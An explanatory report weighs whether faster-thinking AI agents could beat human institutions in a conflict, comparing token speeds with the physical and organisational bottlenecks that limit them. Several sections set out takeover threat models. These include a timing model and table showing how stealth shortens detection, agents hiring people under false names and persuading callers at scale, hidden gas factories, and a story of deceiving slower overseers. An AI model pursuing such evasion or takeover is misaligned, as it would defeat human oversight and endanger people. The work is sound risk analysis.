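# Speed of AI agents as an advantage in strategic conflict with humans

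## How fast AI agents are and what speed means in a conflict

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing and running code, operating websites and checking the results. Agents already finish many office and programming tasks in a fraction of the time a skilled person needs. AI safety researchers study what would happen if misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, came into open conflict with human institutions. Much of that discussion concerns agents far more intelligent than people. A narrower question is whether agents of roughly human ability, no cleverer than a competent officer, trader or hacker, could beat governments and companies simply because they think and act faster.

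Some writers hold that a large enough speed advantage would decide a conflict between AI agents and humans, because the agents would make their last move while people were still working out the first. Others answer that events can move only as fast as factories, armies, courts and shipping allow, so a fast-thinking agent would spend most of its time waiting. A third group expects the human side to have equally fast machines. Choosing between these views requires knowing how fast agents are at particular tasks and how much time a defender has.

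### Serial speed, throughput and latency

The word "speed" covers several different quantities. *Serial speed* is how fast one agent gets through steps that must follow one another. A barista who has to grind, brew and steam in that order takes two minutes to make a coffee. *Throughput* is the work that many agents finish per hour in parallel. One barista serves 30 coffees an hour and five serve 150, but each coffee still takes two minutes to make. *Latency* is the delay between a request or signal and the reply to it. If a café has one barista and three people are already waiting to order, the next customer waits eight minutes for a drink that takes two minutes to make.

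An attacker needs serial speed and low latency when they must see the defender's response before choosing their next move, and throughput when they want to try the same trick on ten thousand targets.

The *speed ratio* for a task is the time a skilled human takes to complete it divided by the time an AI agent takes. The ratio varies from task to task, and much confusion about fast AI comes from treating it as one number.

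### Why clock rates mislead

The largest estimate of AI's speed advantage over humans comes from comparing hardware. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, completes about a billion clock cycles a second (1 GHz), while neurons fire up to about a hundred times a second. The ratio makes machines appear to think ten million times faster than people. The AI researcher Ege Erdil attributed a version of this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and rejected it in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024).

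Erdil objects that no useful thought takes only one clock tick. Fetching a number from the memory nearest to the chip's arithmetic units takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. These delays add up. An A100, a common AI chip of the time, needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that neural networks mostly consist of. A multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds or so. A typical language model has about 100 layers, each with at least two of these multiplications, and they must run one after another. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model produces 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. A 1 GHz clock ticks 20 million times in 20 milliseconds, so the time needed for a single token cancels the whole ten-million-fold advantage.

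The chip can handle many users' requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which increases throughput but doesn't make any one chain of thought faster.

One reader of the post objected that the same point applies to neurons, since a single firing doesn't produce a useful thought either. Erdil agreed and took this as another reason to drop the comparison. The same reader made a better argument about future machines. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01, and circuits that can use more power can usually run faster. This is a fair reason to think that much faster machine minds are physically possible, but it doesn't give a speed ratio for any existing agent.

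Erdil did not dispute that AIs can outpace people at many tasks, but the ratio of AI speed to human speed varies widely between tasks. A fast typist writes about one word a second, and Erdil estimated that a model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 20 words in that time, for a ratio of 20. For multiplying 32-bit integers, the ratio is ten billion or more. In 1997, a chess program on a home computer could match the best human players only if it had far more time to think than they did, so the ratio for that task was well below one. If an agent cannot do a task at all, it has no speed ratio for that task, however fast it works.

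### Token rates in late 2026

The standard service for leading models still runs at close to 50 tokens a second. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Artificial Analysis measured 45 to 49 tokens a second for the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. It measured up to 69 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The companies now also sell speed as a separate product.

OpenAI announced the fastest of these services on 13 August 2026, in *Previewing Ultrafast mode*. It runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the speed of the standard tier, and opened as a limited preview for selected customers. It uses chips from Cerebras, each made from an entire silicon wafer. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), Cerebras promised the speed "without any quality compromise". At 750 tokens a second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, a fifteenth of Erdil's minimum of 20 milliseconds.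 Erdil's minimum therefore depended on the GPUs of the day and how companies ran them, and a commenter had already suggested in 2024 that Cerebras-style chips could beat it. The reasoning behind the minimum still holds, since even 1.3 milliseconds is more than a million clock ticks.

In October OpenAI offered the same kind of service for GPT-6 Astra, at up to eight times the model's standard speed (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*). Based on the measured standard rates, eight times is 360 to 390 tokens a second. OpenAI expanded access to Ultrafast again in November, when it launched GPT-6.2 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

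The most capable model is not the fastest. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for intelligence in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in late November, and its fast mode is up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. OpenAI had already passed 1,000 tokens a second in February with a smaller model for programming, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. Erdil had described the general tradeoff, in which a model with fewer layers produces each token sooner but the tokens are worse.

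### From tokens to tasks

Three English words take up about four tokens, so 750 tokens a second is some 560 words a second, or 33,750 a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute. On this comparison the model is 225 times faster than a person talking. (Erdil's more cautious conversion, 20 words to 50 tokens, would make it 120.)

A ratio of 225 is much too high for real work. The first reason is that current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which the user mostly does not see but which also consume tokens. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at several effort settings. Between the lowest and highest settings, output speed fell only from 49 to 45 tokens a second, but the wait before the answer began rose from 3 to 200 seconds, and the time per task grew sixfold, from 3.1 to 19.2 minutes. The extra time improved quality, raising the model's score on the firm's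 intelligence index from 43 to 57.

A person who knows the answer to a question can speak a 150-word reply in a minute. Astra at full effort spends 200 seconds on hidden reasoning and about four more on the words, so it takes more than three times as long. If the whole process ran eight times faster, Astra would need about 26 seconds and be a little over twice as fast as the person. But if the person needed an hour to work out the answer, Astra would be about 140 times as fast at that same token rate.

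Tool calls also slow agents down. Artificial Analysis calculates minutes per task by dividing the number of tokens by the output speed, which leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for a program to finish or a page to load. OpenAI tried to include such delays when it simulated GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75. Faster tokens would shorten only part of that time, so a fourteenfold token rate does not make a whole task fourteen times faster. OpenAI expects a similarly modest gain for its own researchers, who used to launch a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. It expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day.

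Errors and retries also add time. If Astra's 72.6% is taken as its chance of success on each attempt and it starts over after each failure, the average time per finished task rises from 40 minutes to 55. That assumes it notices every failure immediately, which it may not. Keverenge wrote that early testers of GPT-6.2 ran into unproductive loops and tasks that the model declared finished too soon. A faster chip would only make an agent repeat such loops faster. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that there was still room to do better.

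OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 gives better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens than its predecessors. An agent that needs fewer tokens finishes a task sooner at the same token rate.

No single AI agent combines the highest capability with the lowest latency, the delay before it begins to reply. In the 2025 essay *Ultra Instinct*, the roboticist Eric Jang estimated that chat models took about half a second to begin a reply. He called this "1-2hz intelligence", meaning one or two reactions a second, whereas people in conversation manage five to ten. Some small models now begin an answer in under half a second, and the quickest on Artificial Analysis' list takes 0.19 seconds. The strongest models at full effort take minutes.

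### What long projects show

Projects that take experts years are a better guide to how fast agents do serious work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning that a computer has verified every step. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days (Anthropic, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company Axiom Math (2026) reported that dozens of agents directed by its staff took 24 days to write a complete machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

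*A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013) describes a six-year effort by Gonthier and colleagues to formalize one early piece of the same classification. That is about 90 times as long as the agents' 24 days, and the agents' job was far larger. But the agents started from libraries of formal mathematics of a kind that Gonthier's team had to build for itself.

These figures mix serial speed with throughput, and one can't be inferred from the other. Suppose the "dozens" of agents on the Fermat proof were 30, which makes 330 agent-days of work over 11 days. A single agent of the same serial speed would have needed somewhere between 11 days, if none of the work could be split, and eleven months, if it split perfectly. Formal mathematics is also unusually easy to split, because a researcher can state lemmas in advance, have different agents prove them at the same time, and verify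 the results with a proof checker. In an attack on a defended target, more steps must wait for the outcome of the previous one, and the opponent can influence that outcome. The projects are strong evidence that teams of agents can do years of expert thinking in weeks, but weaker evidence about how fast one agent can get through a series of moves and replies.

### The race between attack and response

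The speed ratio an attacker needs depends on the defender's *response time*, the time the defender takes to detect an attack, decide on a response and carry it out. It also depends on the *point of no return*, the moment after which the slower side can no longer undo the faster side's gains without losses it is unwilling to accept. A company under attack can nearly always switch off all its servers, but if it is unwilling to accept a week without sales, its point of no return comes earlier than the engineering alone would suggest.

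Speed decides a contest only if

attack time < detection time + decision time + execution time

where attack time runs from the attacker's first detectable act to the point of no return, and the three terms on the right make up the response time, counted from the same act.

For example, a defender might need 2 hours to notice an attack, 6 to decide how to respond and 4 to act, while the attack would take 48 hours at human speed.

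| Attacker | Attack time (h) | Detection + decision + execution (h) | Who gets there first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human speed, in the open | 48 | 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 | Defender |
| 10 times faster at every step | 4.8 | 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 | Attacker |
| 10 times faster at half the work, no faster at the rest | 26.4 | 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 | Defender |
| Human speed, unnoticed for 40 hours | 48 | 40 + 6 + 4 = 50 | Attacker |
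| Twice as fast, unnoticed for 15 hours | 24 | 15 + 6 + 4 = 25 | Attacker |

In the third row, 24 of the attacker's 48 hours go to steps that faster thinking does not shorten, such as waiting for a delivery or another person's signature. The attacker loses at any speed ratio, because those 24 hours alone exceed the 12 the defender needs.

The last two rows show that stealth can substitute for speed. An hour's delay in detection helps the attacker as much as an hour cut from the attack, so a slow attacker who stays hidden can beat a defender who would have stopped the same attack in the open. Stealth can also reduce the attack time on the left-hand side, because preparation that leaves nothing to detect does not count towards it. If the human-speed attacker does 40 of the 48 hours' work invisibly, only 8 hours remain after the first detectable act, which is less than the defender's 12.

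Speed can make an attack harder to hide, since a burst of activity at inhuman pace may set off an alarm. But an early alarm helps little if the defender is slow to decide and act. If the tenfold-faster attacker in the second row makes so much noise that the defender notices within five minutes, deciding and acting still take 10 hours, and the attack is over in less than 5. Human decisions also limit how much time OpenAI saves by using Ultrafast on its own outages. The model reads logs, suggests causes and helps prepare a fix in a fraction of the former time, "while engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment", as OpenAI put it. People still need time to approve the fix and put it into service. Delegation, letting a machine act without waiting for human approval, would cut that time too, but would expose the defender to the machine's mistakes.

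Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the attacker wins. The attacker must also be able to reach a point of no return. An agent that takes over a thousand computers in a minute gains little if their owners can wipe and restore them the next week. The American strategist John Boyd described a long conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that both sides repeat until one of them collapses. A defender who loses an early round can still win a later one if the early loss was reversible.

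## The case that speed alone could decide a conflict

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch spent years explaining how AI could go catastrophically wrong. Listeners kept asking for a specific story, but whenever he told one, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. So he began showing them slow-motion footage of people on a station platform, filmed from a train as it stops. The crowd barely moves for two minutes. Critch then asks viewers to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions ten million times faster than people do. To these systems, humans would look like plants or rocks, and might fare as plants and insects have under human civilization.

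The figure of ten million comes from the comparison of clock rates that Erdil rejected, but a much smaller speedup is enough to make a crowd look almost motionless. The filmmaker seems to have shot the footage at 1,300 frames a second and shown it at 50, which slows time 26-fold, close to Erdil's estimate of 20 for writing text. Viewers have to imagine for themselves what the fast mind could do to the people on the platform. Critch meant the film as an aid to intuition and judged it by its effect on about 30 listeners, half of whom saw it. Those who did spent longer coming up with their own ways for things to go wrong.

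### Minds that find the world slow

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a mind that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, contrasts it with a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people cannot do at all. Of the three, only a speed superintelligence needs neither many minds nor greater cleverness than a human's.

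Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagined a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours, and meanwhile order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, so the fall would actually seem to last an hour and a quarter.) But it could not catch the cup without a hand that moved as fast as it thought. Bostrom suggested that such a mind might cope with the slowness of the outside world by being very small or living in a virtual one.

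In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the faster side in a conflict with aliens. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit a second, forming a message whose frames arrive ten years apart. Humanity works out that it lives in a simulation run by much slower aliens. A million years later, the aliens explain how to reply. Within half an hour of alien time, the humans study the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid and talk them into granting internet access. They then send disguised orders to laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive by mail, which produces self-assembling machines. The takeover lasts three alien days, or half a billion human years.

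Those figures imply a speed ratio of about 60 billion, 6,000 times Critch's number. Yudkowsky also made the humans cleverer than the aliens, whose Einsteins might be only as clever as human undergraduates, and he credits the victory to both advantages. The story therefore can't show how much the humans would have achieved through speed alone. Even at 60 billion to one, most of humanity is frozen during the wait, and the humans need alien laboratories and a gullible alien to move matter for them.

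### How fast a mind could run

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares derive a ratio of 10,000. They start from the same ten-million-fold gap between transistors and neurons, but allow 1,000 sequential transistor operations for the work of one neural spike. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call this allowance very generous and say they are estimating what is physically possible. Their ratio is about 44 times that of the fastest flagship service of 2026, which writes 225 times as fast as a person speaks.

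They add that strong superiority on one or two dimensions might be enough for a decisive advantage, and cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example of a small advantage that had large effects. But the conquistadors did not think faster than the people they conquered. The example is evidence for the power of better technology and planning, so it supports the case for speed only if fast thinking produces those things in time.

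In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern starts with a Cerebras demonstration in which a language model finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds, and lists ways to cut that time. Engineers could design a terser programming language for models, so that a whole program takes only a few tokens. They could train a model to do in a few internal steps the reasoning it now writes out at length. They could also build a chip with one model's weights wired into it, run it at a higher clock speed and cool it in liquid. With all these changes, Gwern "wouldn't be surprised" by 10 milliseconds, a further 150-fold gain. An agent could then write and run a program in less time than a signal takes to make a round trip across a network.

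Each of these methods is plausible on its own, but the total is a guess because Gwern does not calculate how the gains would combine. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs that quickly.

### Four advantages at a ratio of 100

Deciding a conflict may not require speeds anywhere near these limits. If agents think 100 times faster than humans, the humans get 3.65 days of thinking for each year the agents get. That is about 29 working hours if the humans work eight hours a day and the agents never stop. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, compares advanced AI to a country of 50 million geniuses. Amodei assumed that the country takes only ten cognitive actions for each human one, although AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than people. At that ratio, humans would get about five weeks of thinking for each year the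 AI gets. He also assumed that the geniuses are more capable than any Nobel laureate, so his case does not depend on speed alone.

A fast agent can deliberate longer before each move. When a human commander has an hour to choose, the agent has the equivalent of 100 hours. In a conversation, it can consider a sentence from several angles, check a fact online and still seem to answer at once. It can also plan while its opponent decides. Gwern describes a model that prepares responses to a person's most likely answers before the person has given one. The value of the extra time depends on the problem, and it adds nothing if a good officer can find the best move in ten minutes.

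A faster agent can also make several moves before its opponent responds. Suppose each move would take a human attacker 24 hours and the defender needs 12 hours to respond. The human would be halfway through the first move when the response came. An agent working 100 times faster would finish a move every 14.4 minutes and complete 50 in that time. But if each move includes a one-hour wait that the agent can't shorten, it would complete only nine.

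Organizations add to the human disadvantage in speed because they react more slowly than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retailer. An employee can try to stop the thief immediately, but only because the company planned for theft months or years earlier. When an attack fits no existing procedure, the organization has to plan its response while the attack is under way.

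A government's response may arrive after the situation it was meant to address has changed. If the government needs six hours to turn a report into an order, an agent working 100 times as fast as humans has had the equivalent of 25 days to change its position. Delay weakens broad responses less than precise ones. An order to block one compromised account is useless if the agent has moved to another, but cutting power to the whole building works as long as the agent is still running there.

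The remaining advantage is that an agent could give its full attention to thousands of conversations at once. It could research large numbers of people, telephone them under different pretexts, and drop anyone it failed to persuade. With enough calls under way, it might recruit many helpers before the people it had called compared notes. Speed explains only part of this. At 750 tokens a second, one stream of output could supply the agent's words for 225 conversations if it talked without pause, or 450 if it listened half the time, and fewer if it reasoned before speaking. Thousands of conversations would take more streams, so the advantage comes mainly from throughput, and several thousand agents talking at human speed would have it too.

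### When a simple adversary is fast enough

Gwern argues that an agent of human ability could beat people who are cleverer than it is, because speed, precision of control and intelligence can substitute for one another. For example, a crude robotic arm can perform surprisingly well if its controller corrects it every few milliseconds. Gwern also thinks a faster adversary may gain an advantage out of proportion to its lead in speed. A trader who is a nanosecond ahead may win most of the trades and turn a rival's profit into a loss. A virus has no intelligence, but it reproduces too fast for many of its adversaries to keep up.

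Gwern's clearest example is a robotic hand that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. It can win every round without a theory of its opponent, because it sees which shape the human hand is forming before it has to commit to its own. A player could remove this advantage by writing down a choice beforehand and keeping to it. People in a conflict can also hide their plans, for instance by meeting in a room without electronics. At a speed ratio of 100, though, they would have to do a year's worth of secret planning in under four days.

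Gwern also notes that a somewhat smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed. The trading, virus and robot-hand examples illustrate that a fast, simple adversary can win some contests, but Gwern gives no rule for how much speed makes up for a given gap in intelligence, or in which contests it can. Games such as StarCraft, in which fast programs have beaten people, provide better data.

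### From fast thinking to a won conflict

One objection to Critch's film was that it could make viewers forget how slowly physical processes run. The objector asked for at least one concrete attack that speed makes possible for an AI and that humans could not carry out. The best answers started from an agent's ability to hold thousands of conversations. An agent could hold a thousand remote jobs under different names, use the wages to set up companies, and send employees wherever it needed someone physically present. The person who proposed this plan was unsure about its final stage. The agent would also have to open bank accounts and pass job interviews at human pace without being detected.

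In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that the physical world would limit a fast mind. They concede that minds thinking 1,000 times faster would not produce technology 1,000 times faster, and compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

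They then argue that thinking can shorten the remaining hour. A fast mind can look for the answer in old data, find a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whatever the test would have shown. Designers of space probes already work this way because each trial is so expensive. The Human Genome Project, planned for 15 years, finished two years early. It mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using better methods. This gives the argument some support, but the project still took 13 years. Several of the shortcuts also require better judgement, not just more time, and an agent with only human ability might not find them.

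The early steps of the case are supported by real arguments. Yudkowsky, Soares and Gwern give reasons why minds could run much faster than human brains. For any step that consists of thinking, it follows from arithmetic that a faster mind gets more thinking and more moves per hour. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, with examples from science and engineering, that a fast mind can reduce its waiting time. The last step, that these advantages take the agents past a point of no return before a government can stop them, is supported only by illustrations. Critch deliberately leaves it out, and in Yudkowsky's story it depends on self-assembling machines and on opponents who never suspect anything.

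### Loss of control through speed

Speed could also cost humans control without any attack. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out this argument in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) It has four premises:

1. Advancing AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
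2. Faster change reduces people's control over events, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that human involvement is negligible.
4. If humans are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

None of these premises involves an opponent. Premises 1 and 4 concern the general pace of change and are not needed here, because a fight with misaligned agents can take place in an otherwise slow-moving world and the agents' aims already make a bad outcome likely. Premise 2 still applies, since people need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response whether the problem is a new technology or an attack. Grace and her co-authors compare this to a car's stopping distance, part of which the car covers before the driver touches the brake. Premise 3 also applies, but in a conflict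 it becomes the narrower claim that the attack reaches its point of no return before the defender can respond.

The authors also list four things that could be fast. AI systems could act faster than the people they replace, developers could build new AI systems faster than people developed earlier inventions of similar importance, AI could produce other technologies such as weapons faster, and society could change faster as a result. Only the first gives the direct advantage in a conflict discussed here, and the authors class it under a separate argument, about AI's superiority over humans. In *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, AI Impacts gives a counterargument to it: people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. This is more reassuring about a chess program, which has no aims outside the game, than about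 an agent that works against its owner.

Few people have publicly argued for the general version, and *Request for AI risk quotes* says its compilers were struggling to find any. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a similar worry about challenges arriving on "a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for".

Grace and her co-authors list five counterarguments to the argument from speed:

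- AI may not accelerate progress much more than other kinds of technology do.
- Deliberate steering may play only a small part in whether civilizations survive.
- AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the arrival of new ones.
- Anyone predicting something as rare as the destruction of humanity should carry a high burden of proof.
- The argument would justify alarm about many technologies, and it may not pick out the ones that deserve it.

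Most of these objections don't weaken the case about conflict, because a single fast attack doesn't require progress in general to speed up. The objection about faster detection and response does apply. The example limits the defender to 3.65 days of thinking by assuming that humans do all of it, but a defender with equally fast machines could also fit a full year of thinking into that time.

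## The case that the world sets the pace

One reader who answered Critch accepted that an AI might think 100 times as fast as people, but denied that it could therefore do things 100 times as fast. Moving an object or waiting for a reply would still take as long as before. Steps like these are *bottlenecks*. Faster thinking does not shorten them, so they limit how quickly the whole task can be finished. People who hold that the world sets the pace expect bottlenecks to slow misaligned agents too, which would leave human institutions time to notice and respond.

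### Machines, signals and people

Another reader gave the example of a military drone that needs an operator's confirmation before it fires. An AI that seized the drone could skip the confirmation, but it could not make the drone fly 100 times faster. A moving object's energy grows with the square of its speed, so the drone would need at least 10,000 times as much energy. If it accelerated over the same distance, it would have a hundredth of the time to gain that energy, so its motor would need a million times the power. Engineers build drones for the loads they expect, so no drone has reserves that large, and neither do the factory robots an AI might use to build its own drone army.

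Skipping the operator's confirmation can still matter a great deal when the rest of the attack is fast. Suppose confirmation takes 30 seconds. If the drone needs ten minutes to reach its target, skipping confirmation shortens the attack by less than 5%. But if the drone is already circling overhead and needs two seconds to fire, the attack takes two seconds instead of 32.

Signals also can't travel faster than light, which takes about 67 milliseconds to go halfway round the Earth. For an AI running at Critch's ten million times human speed, that is almost eight days of thinking time, but at 100 times human speed it is under seven seconds. The delay is therefore a much stronger objection to Critch's figure than to more modest ones.

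An AI that wanted to take over would have to deal with humans, as one reader pointed out, and would move at their pace while it did. A phone call with a person may take ten minutes however fast the AI thinks. An agent can make thousands of calls at once, but if a guard will open the door only after the manager has agreed, the agent has to win over the manager first. Someone replied that this gives an advantage to AIs that avoid relying on people, and to people who delegate more decisions to AIs, so AIs may come to depend less on people.

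The reader who gave the drone example also conceded that an AI might pursue its goals 100 times more efficiently with drones flying at their normal speed, if it found a way to use them that did far more damage to an opponent's morale and coordination. That gain would come from a better plan, so an agent of human ability would get it only if thinking for longer led it to such a plan.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

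In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the benefits of AI, Amodei gives a more general account of what limits a fast mind. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, the marginal return to pilots (the gain from adding one more) is low. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and on what timescale.

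Amodei is describing the country of geniuses from his later essay, here working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anything that slows such a system will also slow agents of human ability. He lists five such factors. In the right-hand column, this report applies them to an attacker, which Amodei does not do.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's examples | For an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and people take time to communicate | Deliveries, replies and machines take as long as they do for anyone |
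| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without more accelerator data | Some facts about the defender come out only when the defender reacts |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | No amount of planning covers everything that may happen |
| Constraints from humans | Regulation and misplaced fears held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Laws do not bind an attacker who is willing to break them |
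| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | The same limits apply |

Intrinsic complexity reduces the value of thinking time more directly than any other factor. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every hour, measuring the starting point 100 times more accurately extends the forecast by less than seven hours, and faster thinking does not improve the measurement. War is not literally a chaotic system, but a commander who can't forecast far ahead has to act, watch what happens and adjust, and faster thinking does not shorten the time spent watching.

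Amodei still estimates that major discoveries in biology, which now come about once a year, could come ten or more times as often. That gain is modest for millions of fast, brilliant researchers, which supports the claim that results lag behind thought. But a tenfold speedup would cut the attacker's time in the earlier example from 48 hours to about 5, less than the 12 the defender needed, so the lag alone doesn't protect the defender.

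He also argues that the other factors severely limit what intelligence can do at first, but that over time intelligent systems find ways around them, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals. An attack that lasts hours or days falls in the short run and leaves no time to invent such workarounds, though an attacker who prepares unnoticed for a year has more options. One commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them. That is a fair question about superhuman systems with years to work, but it has less force when applied to agents of human ability that must win within a week.

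### Human and organizational change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about institutions. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society through a long process of adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. They expect this to hold even if AI systems learn to improve themselves, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems.

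Much of their evidence comes from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra distinguished two delays in this kind of learning: developers must wait for real-world failures, and people may refuse to be guinea pigs in the meantime.

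Narayanan wrote on a slide for the World Bank, "Adoption happens at human speed." Figures on the slide, from August 2024, showed that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the position does not depend on AI being weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials take years. They call such a bottleneck the starting point of analysis, because the next step is to ask whether simulated testing or different regulation could shorten the trials.

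Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. An attack on a government is more like that research than like a mathematical proof, because the attacker has no proof checker to test whether the next move is sound. If agents handle such work badly, their high speed ratio in mathematics is weak evidence of how they would fare in a conflict.

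The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the speed of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to arrange it. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. In the group's own forecast, the most important adopters are AI developers, governments and armed forces. Focusing on the most aggressive adopters makes more sense for a conflict, because a misaligned agent needs only a few careless organizations with access to something important.

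### From ideas to products

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, described how AIs no smarter than people might defeat humanity. In his scenario, the servers used to train the first human-level AI could run up to hundreds of millions of copies of it for a year. The copies would be put to work on tasks such as scientific research, but they could conspire and gather their resources at sites where people could not interfere. The scenario depends more on the number of AIs than on their speed, but one objection to it applies to both.

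The objection is that turning research results into products takes time. Engineers refine a physical design through several prototypes, and manufacturers need components that may be out of stock. Customer trials, regulatory approval, marketing and sales follow, while competitors lobby to hinder the company. The first developer might have human-level AI to itself for only six months to two years. In that time, hundreds of millions of new researchers could produce a huge number of designs but very few finished products, and making each researcher 100 times faster would mostly produce more designs.

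The person who raised this objection still found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and thought it did not require so many copies. The company could raise money against its designs before it had anything to sell. Governments might also prefer to have the AIs work on weapons, surveillance and acquiring resources, which produces benefits sooner than civilian research and brings the AIs closer to the means of force.

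### Which steps decide the contest

Almost any plan for taking power includes slow steps. These steps keep speed from deciding the conflict only if the attacker cannot reach the point of no return without them and they take longer than the defender's response.

Suppose 6 of the 48 hours in the earlier example are waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. To finish before the 12-hour response, the attacker must do the other 42 hours of work in less than 6 hours, which requires a speed ratio above 7. If 11 hours are waiting, the ratio must exceed 37. If 12 or more are waiting, no ratio is high enough. Any waiting the attacker completes unnoticed beforehand doesn't count.

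*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, lists four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity: the aim itself, control of key physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. One route his team considered was manufacturing a few hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases, somewhat less than the world's annual output of plastic. However fast the AI thought, it would have to hide the factories for as long as they needed to run.

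Causing extinction is much harder than winning, however. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI that had gained control could take as long as it liked to finish killing everyone. The years of gas production would then come after humans had irreversibly lost control, so the delay would not help them.

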